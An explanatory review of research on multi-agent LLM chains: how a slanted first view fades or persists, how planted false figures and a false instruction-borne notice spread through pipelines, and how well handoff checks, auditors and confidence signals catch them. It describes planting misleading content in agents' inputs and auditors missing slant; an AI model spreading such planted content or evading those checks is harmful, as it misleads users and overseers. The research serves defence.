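The first agent's shift equals about half a point on the seven-point scale the agents used. A mirrored set of comments against the recall moved the agent the other way. There is no correct stance on a recall, so these figures measure influence, not error.

The choice of first model made a large difference. The same comments moved Claude by 0.28, GPT by 0.17 and Gemini by 0.07. The arrangement of the rest of the chain seemed to matter much less. The later agents kept an average shift of +0.116 in chains that used one model throughout and +0.079 in mixed chains, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper's abstract says the arrangement "does not matter at all", but its appendix says more cautiously that no difference was detected. With only 32 cases, the study could have missed a moderate benefit from mixing models.

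In another condition, all three agents saw the comments, and more of the shift survived to the end of the chain.

### Why the influence faded

Hsu and colleagues describe each judgment as a weighting between the stance an agent receives and the stance its own evidence implies. In symbols, this is

s = w·m + (1 − w)·b,

where s is the stance the agent gives, m is the inherited stance, and b is the agent's own reading of the evidence. The weight w runs from 0, if the agent ignores its predecessor, to 1, if it copies it.

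Suppose w is 0.6. An agent that reads the evidence as +1 but inherits a +3 ends up at 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. An agent that reads the evidence as +2 but inherits a neutral 0 ends up at 0.8, because the evidence pulls it away from neutrality. Hsu and colleagues could distinguish this effect from a general preference for caution because they had also asked each model for its stance given only the official evidence. The later agents moved back towards that stance rather than towards zero.

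In the formula, the second agent's own reading is the same whether or not its predecessor saw the comments, so it cancels out when you subtract one chain from the other. That leaves w times the first agent's shift, and the slant fades because w is less than 1. On these figures, w was about 0.61 at the first handoff and 0.74 at the second.

Whether that counts as anchoring depends on how much weight the inherited stance deserved. If two equally good commentators read the same file and make unrelated mistakes, the second should give both readings equal weight, so w should be 0.5. A third commentator receives a view that already combines two readings, so w should be about 0.67. The agents' weights were slightly higher than these. But two copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so another copy's reading deserves less weight than this calculation gives it. On the other hand, the first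 agent had seen a set of comments that the others hadn't, although they had no way of knowing that the set was slanted.

The formula also helps explain the condition in which every agent saw the comments. There, the comments shift each agent's own reading as well as the inherited stance, so returning to that reading doesn't remove the slant. But the formula alone would predict no fading in that condition, and the slant did fade somewhat. Perhaps agents rely on the comments less when they also have another commentator's judgment to consider.

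### Where a longer chain would end

Three agents are too few to show whether the influence eventually disappears. If every handoff kept the same share of the shift, about 68%, only about +0.005 would remain by the tenth agent. But the first handoff removed 0.066 and the second only 0.027. If the losses kept shrinking at that rate, the shift would level off at about +0.06, a third of its original size.

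Both curves are compatible with the data. The steady decline misses the second agent's result by about 0.01, which is a small error for an experiment with 32 cases. The levelling curve fits all three results exactly, but a curve with three adjustable numbers can always do that. The difference matters to a developer with a ten-agent chain, because the steady decline predicts a negligible slant at the end and the levelling curve predicts a lasting one.

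Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains, with 100 handoffs. Each agent was a new session of Gemini 3.0 Flash that saw only the previous message and an instruction to share its important parts with the next agent. In one study, they started with ten texts about artificial sweeteners that made the same points with different degrees of certainty. On a scale from 0 (heavily hedged) to 10 (absolutely certain), the texts began up to 4.8 points apart. After 100 handoffs, the confident texts had become more cautious and the hedged ones more confident, so that all were within 0.6 points of each other, at around 4.4.

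The starting tone still had a small effect at the end. Texts that began confident ended at 4.54 on average, and texts that began hedged ended at 4.29. A constant weight like the one estimated for the recall chains would have left no measurable difference after 100 handoffs, so this result makes a levelling curve more plausible. The task was quite different, though, because the agents only relayed a text and had no evidence to return to. They converged on the model's usual tone, which was unrelated to how certain anyone should be about sweeteners.

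Ghafouri and Ferrara also tracked which political arguments survived. Their starting texts each contained two strong and two weak arguments about a housing proposal or a controversial campus speaker, classified using earlier research into what people find persuasive. After 100 handoffs, the chains preserved 25% of the content of the strong arguments and 14% of the weak ones, but arguments for and against a policy survived about equally. When arguments were passed along alone, their strength made little difference. The environmental case for new housing kept 34% of its content when passed along alone, but only 14% when passed along with the other arguments.

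This result is discouraging for anyone who wants a chain to preserve minority explanations. If agents keep summarising an early list of hypotheses, they will probably drop an unlikely one, even if later evidence would support it.

### Verdicts and reasons

At 366 handoffs, the inherited stance differed from the receiver's own reading. Receivers repeated the inherited stance 76% of the time when the sender was the same model and 53% of the time when it was a different one. When the models differed, 22% of receivers kept their own reading, 20% gave a stance between the two, and 4% gave a stance outside that range.

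The average shift can fade even when agents often copy their predecessor. If six in ten receivers copy and the other four return to their own reading, the group keeps 60% of the shift. The formula may therefore describe the average better than it describes any single agent. The scale also makes copying more likely because it allows only whole numbers, so an agent that would have chosen 1.6 has to answer +1 or +2.

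It's less clear why receivers followed their own model more often. The disagreements were about equally large in both cases, and the message attributed the judgment only to "a previous commentator", so the receiver must have responded to something in the message itself. A model may be more likely to adopt a judgment when the reasons given resemble those it would write, but the experiment didn't test this.

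Hsu and colleagues then varied what the sender passed on. They measured how far receivers ended up from their own reading of the evidence, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the shifts in the table above.

| What the receiver got | Drift from its own reading |
|---|---|
| Stance, confidence and reason | +0.097 |
| Stance and confidence | +0.021 |
| Reason only | +0.067 |

In these chains, a bare verdict had little effect on the receiving models, even with a confidence score attached. The written reason alone, with no number, had more than three times as much effect.

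Forwarding only verdicts would be an obvious safeguard, but the next agent needs the reason to find a mistake in it, or to notice that two agents have reached the same conclusion on incompatible grounds, as the CIA and the Department of Energy did about Iraq's nuclear programme. If the agent has the evidence, it can work out its own reasons, but otherwise it would have to accept or reject the verdict blindly.

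If an agent forwards its reason without its verdict, the next agent may misjudge how strongly its predecessor held the view. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) had a model argue for a given stance on one of 112 debate topics. They then asked a second session of the same model to identify the stance from the argument, choosing from five options that ranged from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". With ordinary prompts, none of the nine models recovered the original stance more than 70% of the time.

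Moderate views were the hardest to recover. GPT-5.4 recovered "agree strongly" 99.6% of the time but "agree" only 14.7%, mainly because mild support came across as strong. Asking it to check its work and allowing it more reasoning raised its overall score from 59% to 78%. The second session had to say what an argument meant, not whether it was right, so the study measures misreading rather than persuasion. Still, an agent that receives a reason for mild suspicion could easily take it as one for strong suspicion.

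### What an auditor would see

A developer worried about slanted comments might look for them in the agents' reasons. Hsu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4.1 compare 2,886 reasons with the ten comments, without telling it which agent wrote each reason or under what condition. GPT-4.1 looked for specific claims from the comments, such as an appeal to vote yes "for the next generation". A reason didn't count if it merely took the same side or made a point already in the official evidence.

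The reasons almost never repeated a claim from the comments, even though the comments had clearly influenced the stances. The test for repeated claims was deliberately strict and depended on one model's judgment, so it could have missed a loose paraphrase, but it covered what an auditor would normally look for.

If the claims did not carry the slant, the first agent may have passed it on by emphasising some parts of the official evidence over others. The legislator's record might contain three points in favour of the recall and three against, and an agent that leaned towards recall could write a fair-sounding paragraph about the three in favour. Hsu and colleagues also found some trace of the comments in the tone of the reasons. Emphasis and tone can both slant a text even when every sentence is true, as in the "insider threat" report.

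Reading the transcripts more carefully is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. A developer can better check for the slant the way the researchers measured it, by running the chain again without the untrusted source and seeing whether the answer changes.

### When models talk to each other

Models also return to a default opinion in conversation, but that opinion may have little to do with evidence. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, assigned opinions to two agents running on the same model and had them argue for five rounds. The 12 topics ranged from vaccination to whether pizza is better than sushi. In five of the six models tested, the two agents' opinions moved closer together. They usually settled after a round or two, often near the opinion the model gave without an assigned one.

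This pull towards the model's default opinion explained more of the movement than any other factor, and the first speaker's initial opinion had very little predictive power. That is only limited reassurance about anchoring, because these agents had no case file. They returned to opinions from their training, rather than to their reading of a set of documents as the recall agents did. When Brockers and colleagues trained one of the models further on messages about climate change, some of which were far from the scientific consensus, its agents settled on correspondingly different opinions.

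Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, found much the same in discussions among 30 agents about climate change, vaccines and gun control. They compared several mathematical models that researchers had developed for human groups. In the simplest, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of the opinions around them. A later version adds a pull towards the person's own initial opinion, and Probine and colleagues added another towards a fixed opinion b that all the agents share:

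next opinion = λ₁ × (average of current opinions) + λ₂ × (initial opinion) + λ₃ × b,

where the three weights add up to 1. Including b reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. The weight on the initial opinion was never above 0.04, even though the prompts kept reminding agents of the stance they had started with.

If a model has no view of its own to return to, other agents may influence it much more. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents discuss the question "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds. Noah was fictional, so neither evidence nor training could supply an answer. When each agent could see its own first opinion throughout, the researchers estimated that the agent gave 82% to 98% of the weight to the current discussion, depending on the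 model, and the rest to its first opinion.

These results fit the weighting formula reasonably well, but the formula can't account for confidence that rises above both the inherited stance and the agent's own reading, because it always places the agent's stance between the two. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026), three agents diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms and reconsidered for five rounds, each seeing one neighbour's answer. Their stated probability for the correct disease repeatedly rose above the highest figure any of them had started with, although nobody had supplied new evidence.

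Pokharel and Dantu suggest that each agent has a hidden belief that differs from its first answer and keeps pulling its later answers towards that belief. They tested this by estimating the belief from some runs and using it to predict another. The predictions were good for Llama 3.1, poor for gpt-oss and inconclusive for Qwen3. So confidence can rise without new evidence in at least one model, and in this case the rise favoured the right answer. An agent later in a chain would see only the higher confidence figure and couldn't tell whether an earlier agent had found more evidence.

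### Chains in which the first view held

In other designs, the first view persists. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), Bajaj, Singh and colleagues had four agents decide in turn whether to approve invented credit applications. The agents played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. With models of 70 billion parameters or more, the agents agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. With small models, they agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors.

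Agreement alone doesn't prove that the first agent influenced the others, since four copies of one model may read an application in the same way. But changing the order of the roles moved the approval rate by at least 14 percentage points, even with a 70-billion-parameter model, and the rate was lowest when the risk manager went first. That looks like framing, because the applications and the four roles stayed the same.

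Two design differences may explain why these agents didn't drift back as the recall agents did. An application can only pass or fail, so an agent can't move part of the way towards its own reading. The last agent also saw what all the others had written, so the first verdict could influence it directly, as could two more verdicts that might only have repeated the first.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* that early verdicts can snowball in a longer sequence of agents. In each run, 720 agents took turns recommending songs from a list of 48, with a running count of earlier recommendations beside each title. With all 13 models, when the list put the most recommended songs first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts did.

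The count explains the difference. A recall agent heard from one predecessor, whose stance had already moved partway back towards the evidence. A song's count, by contrast, never falls, so each agent saw a total that still included all the early recommendations, plus the later ones that resulted from them. This is close to Eyster and Rabin's line of people who mistake repeated choices for separate pieces of information.

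The two studies disagree about whether better models help. Bajaj and colleagues argue that more capable models make the problem worse, but they compared small and large versions of older models. Hashemi and colleagues tested a wider range, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that models with higher scores on a general intelligence index followed the crowd less. The broader comparison seems the better guide to current models, though its task, recommending songs, is very different from judging evidence.

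In the song experiment, each agent saw the counts before choosing four songs to read, and it could recommend only those four. Popularity therefore affected both which evidence an agent looked at and how it interpreted that evidence. In the recall experiment, Hsu and colleagues gave every agent the same complete file, so an inherited view could affect only how an agent read the evidence. Many working agents do their own searching, so an inherited view would probably fade less for them than it did in the recall chains.

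## Wrong figures in a four-agent financial report pipeline

The recall chains could show influence but not error. A financial report can show error because figures such as a company's costs are either right or wrong. Singh and Pawar planted false figures in a chain of four agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer) and counted how many reached the final report. Only the researcher saw the source documents.

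The questions came from FinanceBench, a set of questions and expert answers based on American companies' official filings. After the researcher extracted the numbers for 140 questions, a program changed two or three numbers in each set of notes, 346 in all. It raised or lowered amounts of money by 15% to 40% and moved percentages by 3 to 12 points. The other three agents then worked as usual.

### From a number to an explanation

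Singh and Pawar illustrate the problem with Boeing. The researcher's notes give its cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates from this that costs rose 8.3% in a year. The writer turns the increase into "significant cost headwinds" and attributes it to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer approves it as sound reasoning. (The error here is about 13%, smaller than any the program was set to plant in an amount of money, so this is probably an invented example.)

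At the first stage, anyone with the filing could find the mistake in seconds. Checking the growth rate also requires the previous year's costs, and checking the explanation requires knowing why costs changed. Someone who corrects the $71.2 billion in the final report must also notice that the 8.3% growth rate and the supply chain explanation depend on it.

Singh and Pawar examined each agent's output in two ways to measure how much harder the errors became to find. GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without access to the filings, looked for suspicious claims. A simple program compared the numbers with reference values, including those in the researcher's notes from before the errors were planted.

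| Output examined | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the decline came when the analyst and the writer reworked the material. The reviewer changed little.

Singh and Pawar conclude that rewriting almost irreversibly destroys the information needed to verify a claim. That seems too strong, since in their own table the program still found two-thirds of the planted figures at the end. The percentages are also shares of all 346 figures, including any that were no longer in the text. In a later experiment with another model and no checks, about a third of the planted figures had disappeared by the writer's draft. If the same happened here, part of the decline came from figures that the program couldn't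 find because the agents had left them out. Those figures could no longer mislead a reader directly, though a growth rate calculated from them might.

Better models find more of the errors, up to a point. Given the researcher's altered notes but no filings, Llama 3 70B found 51.4% of the planted figures and the much newer Qwen3.5-397B found 87.0%. Models were better at spotting false percentages than false amounts of money, because adding several points to a percentage often makes it absurd, while a large company's costs could plausibly be 15% higher. Without the filings, a model can reject such a figure only if it has memorized the right one or finds a contradiction in the text.

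Contradictions can help reviewers find wrong figures. In *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), Claude 5.5 models reviewed research papers in which five numbers contradicted the rest of the paper, and more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers. But those papers still contained the true values or the data to derive them. In the Boeing example, the later agents build everything on the false figure, so a reviewer has no contradiction to find.

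### Checks at each handoff

Singh and Pawar then ran the chain three ways: without checks, with a check after the reviewer, and with a check at every handoff. Each check was a program that compared figures with reference values. At a handoff, it marked a wrong figure and passed a correction to the next agent.

| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
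| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Report quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The paper concludes that the timing of verification matters more than whether it happens at all. But the check at the end could only detect errors. Since it couldn't change the report, the 2.3-point difference between using that check and using none must be chance variation between runs. The experiment compares checks that can lead to a correction with one that can't, so it doesn't show how well a check at the end would work if it could also lead to corrections.

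The same flaw affects the estimated loss of quality. Singh and Pawar report a drop of 0.51 points, from 4.44 to 3.93. But the reports with no check scored 4.16, and a check that changes nothing can't have improved them, so about half of the drop may be chance. The score also measured internal consistency without reference to the true figures, so a consistent report with a false figure could score well. Some loss is still plausible, because in about a third of the cases where a check caught a false figure, the later agents removed it without putting in the correct one, leaving a gap in the report.

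### Why the escape rates mislead

Singh and Pawar also calculated the chance that a planted figure would escape the check at each handoff. It rose from 24.6% at the first handoff to 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third, which they take as evidence that errors become nearly impossible to catch once they are part of a narrative. These are again shares of all 346 figures, but by the third handoff most were no longer in the text. The last column below gives shares of only the figures still in the text, assuming that a check could catch only those.

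| Handoff | Escaped, as a share of all figures | Figures still in the text | Escaped, as a share of those still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | 24.6% | 96.8% | 22% |
| Analyst to writer | 48.3% | 70.2% | 26% |
| Writer to reviewer | 89.3% | 24.6% | 57% |

By this count, the second check was nearly as effective as the first. The third was less effective, but it had only about 85 wrong figures left to find, and these probably included many that the earlier checks had missed.

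Singh and Pawar multiply the three escape rates to predict how many figures will survive:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106.

The measured survival rate was 16.2%, not the 10.6% predicted by multiplying the checks' miss rates. They attribute the gap to changes of format, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B". The larger problem is that the multiplication treats the checks as independent. The first check caught 75.4% of the figures and all three together caught only 76.9%, so 23.1% escaped. A figure written in a way that gets past the first check will often get past the next one too. *Maat* (2026), which describes a system for checking handoffs, warns against this kind of multiplication because agents reuse each other's work.

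Even the 16.2% depends partly on luck. Of the 80 figures that no check caught, at least 24 were missing from the final report anyway, so the agents must have dropped or changed them for other reasons.

### An end check that can correct

Nguyen and Bagci ran a fairer test of where to put a check, again with Claude 5.5 models. They took 24 draft research papers and planted up to six wrong numbers in each, 138 in all. Most of the errors made the paper's own method look better. An agent with access to the raw data then revised each paper.

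| Check | Planted errors left per paper |
|---|---|
| None | 3.08 |
| Available if the agent chose to use it | 2.96 |
| Audit after the revision, with a second revision to fix errors | 0.12 |
| Automatic after every edit | 0 |

The late audit removed nearly all the errors once someone could act on its findings, but it required a second, larger model and another round of work. It also led the agent to change 14 numbers that had originally been calculated correctly, though 13 of these came from one disputed count. The automatic check cost less and worked slightly better. Making the check optional achieved almost nothing with this agent, much as optional red teams did before the Iraq war, but two other Claude models left far fewer errors when offered it.

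This test only partly answers the question for chains, because the agent that fixed the errors still had the data and no series of other agents had built on the numbers. A reviewer at the end of the financial chain would have to send the report back to someone with the filings, who would then need to correct every sentence that depended on the false figure.

Nguyen and Bagci's results also cast doubt on how easily a developer could copy Singh and Pawar's checks, which already had the right values to compare with. A real set of documents may contain thousands of numbers, and a wrong figure is often close to one of them. Among 300 numbers agents had added to papers, a program that looked for matching stored values caught only 1 of 13 errors. Recalculating each number from the raw data, using short code supplied by the agent, caught 12.

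Some of the agents' own mistakes were also much smaller than the ones Singh and Pawar planted. For example, one agent wrote 19.6% where the data gave 19.7%. Singh and Pawar's handoff checks would have missed this because they accepted any difference up to 2% of the value.

Two of Singh and Pawar's conclusions hold up despite these objections. A reviewer without the sources will miss many plausible errors, and a check straight after the first stage can catch most of them if it has the right values. The specific rates may not apply to current systems, because the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, small or older models. Singh and Pawar go beyond the evidence when they claim that late checks are nearly useless and that narrative hides errors almost irreversibly.

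### Errors that nobody planted

Checking the first handoff makes sense if errors start there, as the planted ones did. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced naturally occurring errors in three research systems that search the web and write reports with citations. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report began with the agent that wrote it, so a check at an earlier handoff would have missed them.

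Most of these errors were missing or incomplete citations, but about 31% were claims that the agent's own material did not support. The tracing method may overstate the last agent's share, because it starts from the final report and stops at the first fault it finds. A sentence that was already wrong in the notes and then lost a citation would count against the last agent. In AI-Q, 71% of the sampled sentences in the earlier agents' research notes had a fault, compared with 31% for the final agent.

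Replacing those notes with extracts from the sources raised the share of claims supported by their citations from 64.5% to 69.7%. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so this is only modest evidence of an improvement. The share of accurate citations rose more clearly, from 87.6% to 94.1%. Giving the last agent the sources also lets it correct some of the earlier agents' mistakes, which Singh and Pawar's reviewer could not do.

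Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, reports a large advantage for early checks in a five-stage system that answers questions from retrieved documents. Checks at every stage cut wrong final answers by 82.1%, compared with 18.5% for a check of the output alone. But the two used different detection methods, so the gap can't be attributed to timing. In a small trial on 50 naturally occurring failures, the stage checks flagged 38. The other 12 involved errors that appeared only in the final stage.

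### When later agents can correct the first

In the recall chains, a slant faded when every agent could read the evidence. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline in factual errors in *Hallucination Cascade*. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten familiar topics, including DNA and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and everything written so far. Across the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272 on a scale from 0 to 1.

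The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third in the main experiment. The decline could therefore come from Llama 3 making fewer unsupported claims rather than from agents correcting each other. In a separate comparison of different orders, GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it went first and about 0.33 when it went last, so working from earlier answers did seem to help.

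Lower scores didn't make the answers more accurate. Accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 along the three-agent chains, while a single agent that retrieved documents reached 0.815. Jamshidi and colleagues found that the next agent corrected about 35% of the claims they tracked and weakened 19%, but deleted 11%. True claims with no close match in the list of reference facts also count against an agent's score, so an agent can improve its score by writing less.

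This experiment differs from the financial one in what later agents could know. A model can correct a mistake about photosynthesis from its training, but it is much less likely to know a particular company's costs in a particular year. Jamshidi and colleagues didn't report any results for planted errors, so we don't know how many their chains would have corrected.

### A false notice that reached almost everyone

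Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested teams of three or four agents built with six popular software frameworks. They planted one false statement, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the instructions of the first or coordinating agent. In five frameworks, every agent ended up repeating the notice or relying on it. In the sixth, LangChain, 89.2% did. Some teams included a reviewer, but the reviewer did not reliably stop the notice from spreading.

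This result is worse than the other two, but the experiment's design made correction unlikely. Developers train models to follow their instructions, and the agents had little reason to doubt a notice about where their data was kept. When Xie and colleagues instead put a false claim in an ordinary message, without trying to make it look authoritative, it seldom affected the final product in most settings.

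How far the notice spread also depended on which agent received it first. In two frameworks, a coordinator passed work to the other agents and collected their results. A notice given to the coordinator reached every agent, but one given to a worker affected an average of 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. Each team had four agents, so even the worker that received the notice must often have failed to pass it on.

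Xie and colleagues tried to stop the spread by adding a program that split each message into separate claims and compared them with claims it had already confirmed. It sent contradictions back to the sender for rewriting and could look up uncertain claims in a knowledge base. In tests on three frameworks, the strictest version kept the false claim out of the final product in 94% of runs, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. It used about four and a half times as much text per successful run.

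The program needed to be able to block messages. When it could only detect false claims, just 3.1% of runs ended without the error, compared with 2.2% with no protection. These checks ran throughout the work and still achieved almost nothing when they couldn't correct errors, which supports the explanation for why Singh and Pawar's end check failed.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse as work proceeds, but their measure doesn't show lock-in. It counts the rounds that contained the error before someone intervened, so it would rise with any delay, even if the correction worked perfectly.

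Measuring how far an error has spread is tricky because an agent may mention a false statement in order to reject it. Xie and colleagues excluded such mentions. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a system of travel-planning agents in which the model scoring the results did not exclude them, so an agent that reported another agent's mistake could appear to have made it. Similarly, some of the planted figures still in Singh and Pawar's text after a check may have been there only because an agent was explaining the correction.

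### Figures and framings

All the successful checks on planted errors compared claims with something reliable, such as raw data, a reference value or a knowledge base. There is usually no such reference for checking a framing. The filings give Boeing's costs, but they may not settle whether supply chain disruptions best explain a change in them. Likewise, a program could confirm every figure in the stolen database report headed "insider threat" without establishing that an insider was responsible.

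Even a numerical check depends on someone choosing the right thing to measure. Nguyen and Bagci describe an agent that reported 14 data series instead of 12 because its code counted two variants separately. The recalculation also returned 14, so the number passed. *Maat* reports a similar limit. Its checks can reject only faults that someone has already written as a rule.

A developer could write a rule that every accusation must include the network address behind the login. But the developer would have to think of the outsider before the investigation begins, and a rule written for stolen passwords would not help if the real cause was a faulty backup.

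## Passing doubt from one agent to the next

When no reference value can settle a question, an agent can at least tell the next one how unsure it is. Most handoffs don't require this. An agent passes on only a search query, an answer or a summary, so the receiver can't see whether the sender was nearly certain or almost chose something else.

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* gives the example of an agent choosing among three search queries. The agent may give the first a probability of 95% and the others 3% and 2%, or it may be almost undecided, at 36%, 34% and 30%. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is 0.33 bits in the first case and 1.58 bits in the second, which is almost the maximum for three options. In both cases the agent sends the first query, so the search tool receives the same words and no information about how uncertain the agent was.

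A receiving agent with access to the evidence can judge its strength, but a tidy summary may hide the reason to check it. In another of the paper's examples, someone asks where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The film had two composers, but the summary names only Hans Zimmer and says he was born in Germany. An agent that reads this summary has no reason to ask which composer the person meant.

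The paper also reports that giving an agent an uncertainty signal from the previous agent reduced overconfidence in every language model tested. The result is encouraging but hard to assess, because the paper doesn't explain how overconfidence was measured or what the signal contained.

### Does stated confidence rise?

Little direct evidence exists on whether agents become more certain at each handoff. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's retelling chains, hedged texts became more confident and confident texts more cautious. Pokharel and Dantu saw confidence rise, but their agents kept exchanging answers. Neither study followed a tentative conclusion through a series of agents that each built on it.

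*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often hedges are lost. It tested models condensing messages that contained a claim marked as unverified. The warning was missing from 10% to 13% of summaries and from 36% to 90% of the shorter notes written for an agent's memory, depending on the model. Small models wrote the memory notes, and the study measured whether the label was lost in one handoff, not whether any agent became more confident in the claim.

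*PropUQ-MAS* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a single chain in which stated uncertainty falls while an error survives. Four agents work on a school math problem in which 36 penguins are sunbathing, one-third swim away, and another one-third go into a cave. The planner correctly works out that 12 are left. The critic suggests that the second third might mean a third of the remaining 24, which would leave 16.

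| Agent | Answer | Stated uncertainty about its own step | Uncertainty including what it inherited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 12 | 15% | 15% |
| Critic | 16 | 75% | 77% |
| Refiner | 16 | 20% | 79% |
| Solver | 16 | 10% | 74% |

The critic judged that its own reading was probably wrong. Two handoffs later, the solver gave the same answer with a stated uncertainty of 10%, although the agents had no new information about the penguins. This is compounding certainty, but we can't tell how often it happens from one case chosen as an illustration.

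The 10% may be a fair figure for the solver's own work, since 24 − 8 is 16, but it is misleading if a reader takes it as the chance that the final answer is wrong.

### Adding the inherited doubt back in

The last column of the table comes from PropUQ-MAS, which calculates the risk of error at each step. For an agent with one predecessor, the formula is

risk = 1 − (1 − u) × (1 − a × r),

where u is the agent's uncertainty about its own step and r is the predecessor's risk. The remaining term, a, is the chance that the agent accepts the predecessor's output if that output is wrong. For the solver, this gives

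1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.90 × 0.787) ≈ 0.74.

Nobody can directly observe how much the previous message influences an agent while the chain is running, so each agent reports how heavily it relied on that message. These reports worked surprisingly well as a substitute. When the previous agent was wrong, agents that reported the least reliance repeated the error 5% of the time, and those that reported the most repeated it 97% of the time. Some of the agents that repeated the error might have made it without seeing the previous message.

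Liu and colleagues tested the method on three sets of questions, using open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how often the risk figure was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect risk figure scores 1. The next table gives the results for chains of four agents running on Qwen3-8B.

| Questions | Last agent's own uncertainty | All earlier doubt carried forward | Earlier doubt weighted by reliance |
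|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.505 | 0.672 | 0.680 |
| Programming | 0.562 | 0.573 | 0.577 |
| Medical exams | 0.600 | 0.785 | 0.791 |

Most of the improvement came from simply carrying earlier doubt forward, and the reliance reports added little. Across the main tests of final answers, the median gain was about 7%, and in a few settings the method made the score worse. The method added only about 0.2 seconds per question. It doesn't correct anything, so a developer still has to decide what should happen when the risk is high.

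The formula also treats every extra source as another way to go wrong. If three agents reach the same answer from different documents, the formula assigns a fourth agent a higher risk for relying on all three than for relying on just one. It avoids double counting by ignoring corroboration, even when that corroboration is real.

*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much uncertainty an agent inherits from its earlier decisions. The method runs the agent through a task ten times and samples ten possible decisions at each step, without asking the model about its doubt. After the first few steps, the inherited uncertainty is usually larger than the uncertainty of the current decision, partly because the method adds a term for every earlier step. But leaving out the inherited part made the estimates worse at detecting failures in all five models tested. The method works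 with commercial models but requires about 100 sampled decisions per step.

### Four things an agent can forward

Developers have four main ways to pass doubt on, and each loses something.

| What the agent forwards | What it loses | Cost | Use between developers' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | The reason for the doubt and the rival answers | Almost nothing to send, but a reliable score may need training | Yes, though 80% may mean different things |
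| Verbal explanation | Anything the writer omits or a later summary removes | More text for every later agent to read | Yes |
| List of surviving alternatives | Explanations nobody listed, and the evidence unless the agent adds it | A few lines of text, plus the work of finding alternatives | Yes |
| Internal model states | A form that people can read | Access to the model's internals and extra training | Not normally |

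*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* compares all of these except the list. A small model, Qwen-1.5B, answered each question 20 times by searching the web, and widely varying answers counted as a sign of uncertainty. A second component then predicted from the handoff which questions had shown this uncertainty. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, it scored 0.62 with the answer alone, 0.67 with an added confidence score, 0.79 with a verbal description of the doubt, and 0.87 with the model's internal states.

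Words preserved considerably more of the doubt than a number did. The experiment tested whether the second component could detect the doubt, but didn't test whether this would improve an agent's decisions.

A confidence score can change meaning as it passes between agents. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, recommend keeping track of what a score is about, whose uncertainty it expresses and what decision it will inform. In their example, an employee asks whether a contractor can have an exception to the rules on buying laptops, and the system finds rules for employees but very little about contractors. A model could be 90% confident that its draft agrees with those rules while having almost no basis for answering the question. If it passes on only "confidence: 90%", the next agent can't tell whether the score is about the draft's agreement with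 the rules or about whether the answer is right for a contractor.

Scores can also simply be wrong. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, note that earlier research found untrained confidence signals unreliable, so they train agents to give better ones. Part of the reward is

1 − (y − c)²,

where c is the stated probability of being right, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time. If it always says 60%, its average reward is 0.76. If it always says 90%, its average reward is only 0.67, because confident mistakes are expensive.

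Fan and colleagues tested trained agents on questions that require several steps. A single agent answered about 50% correctly, while a chain that passed on no confidence scores answered about 47% correctly. Adding trained scores made the chain more accurate than either. The second agent learned to use the scores, and changing them changed its decisions. This method requires a kind of retraining that developers usually can't do on rented commercial models.

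Without such training, a score alone may have little effect. Written reasons had more influence on the agents in Hsu and colleagues' study, but they can also pass on the sender's slant.

### Keeping the rival answers

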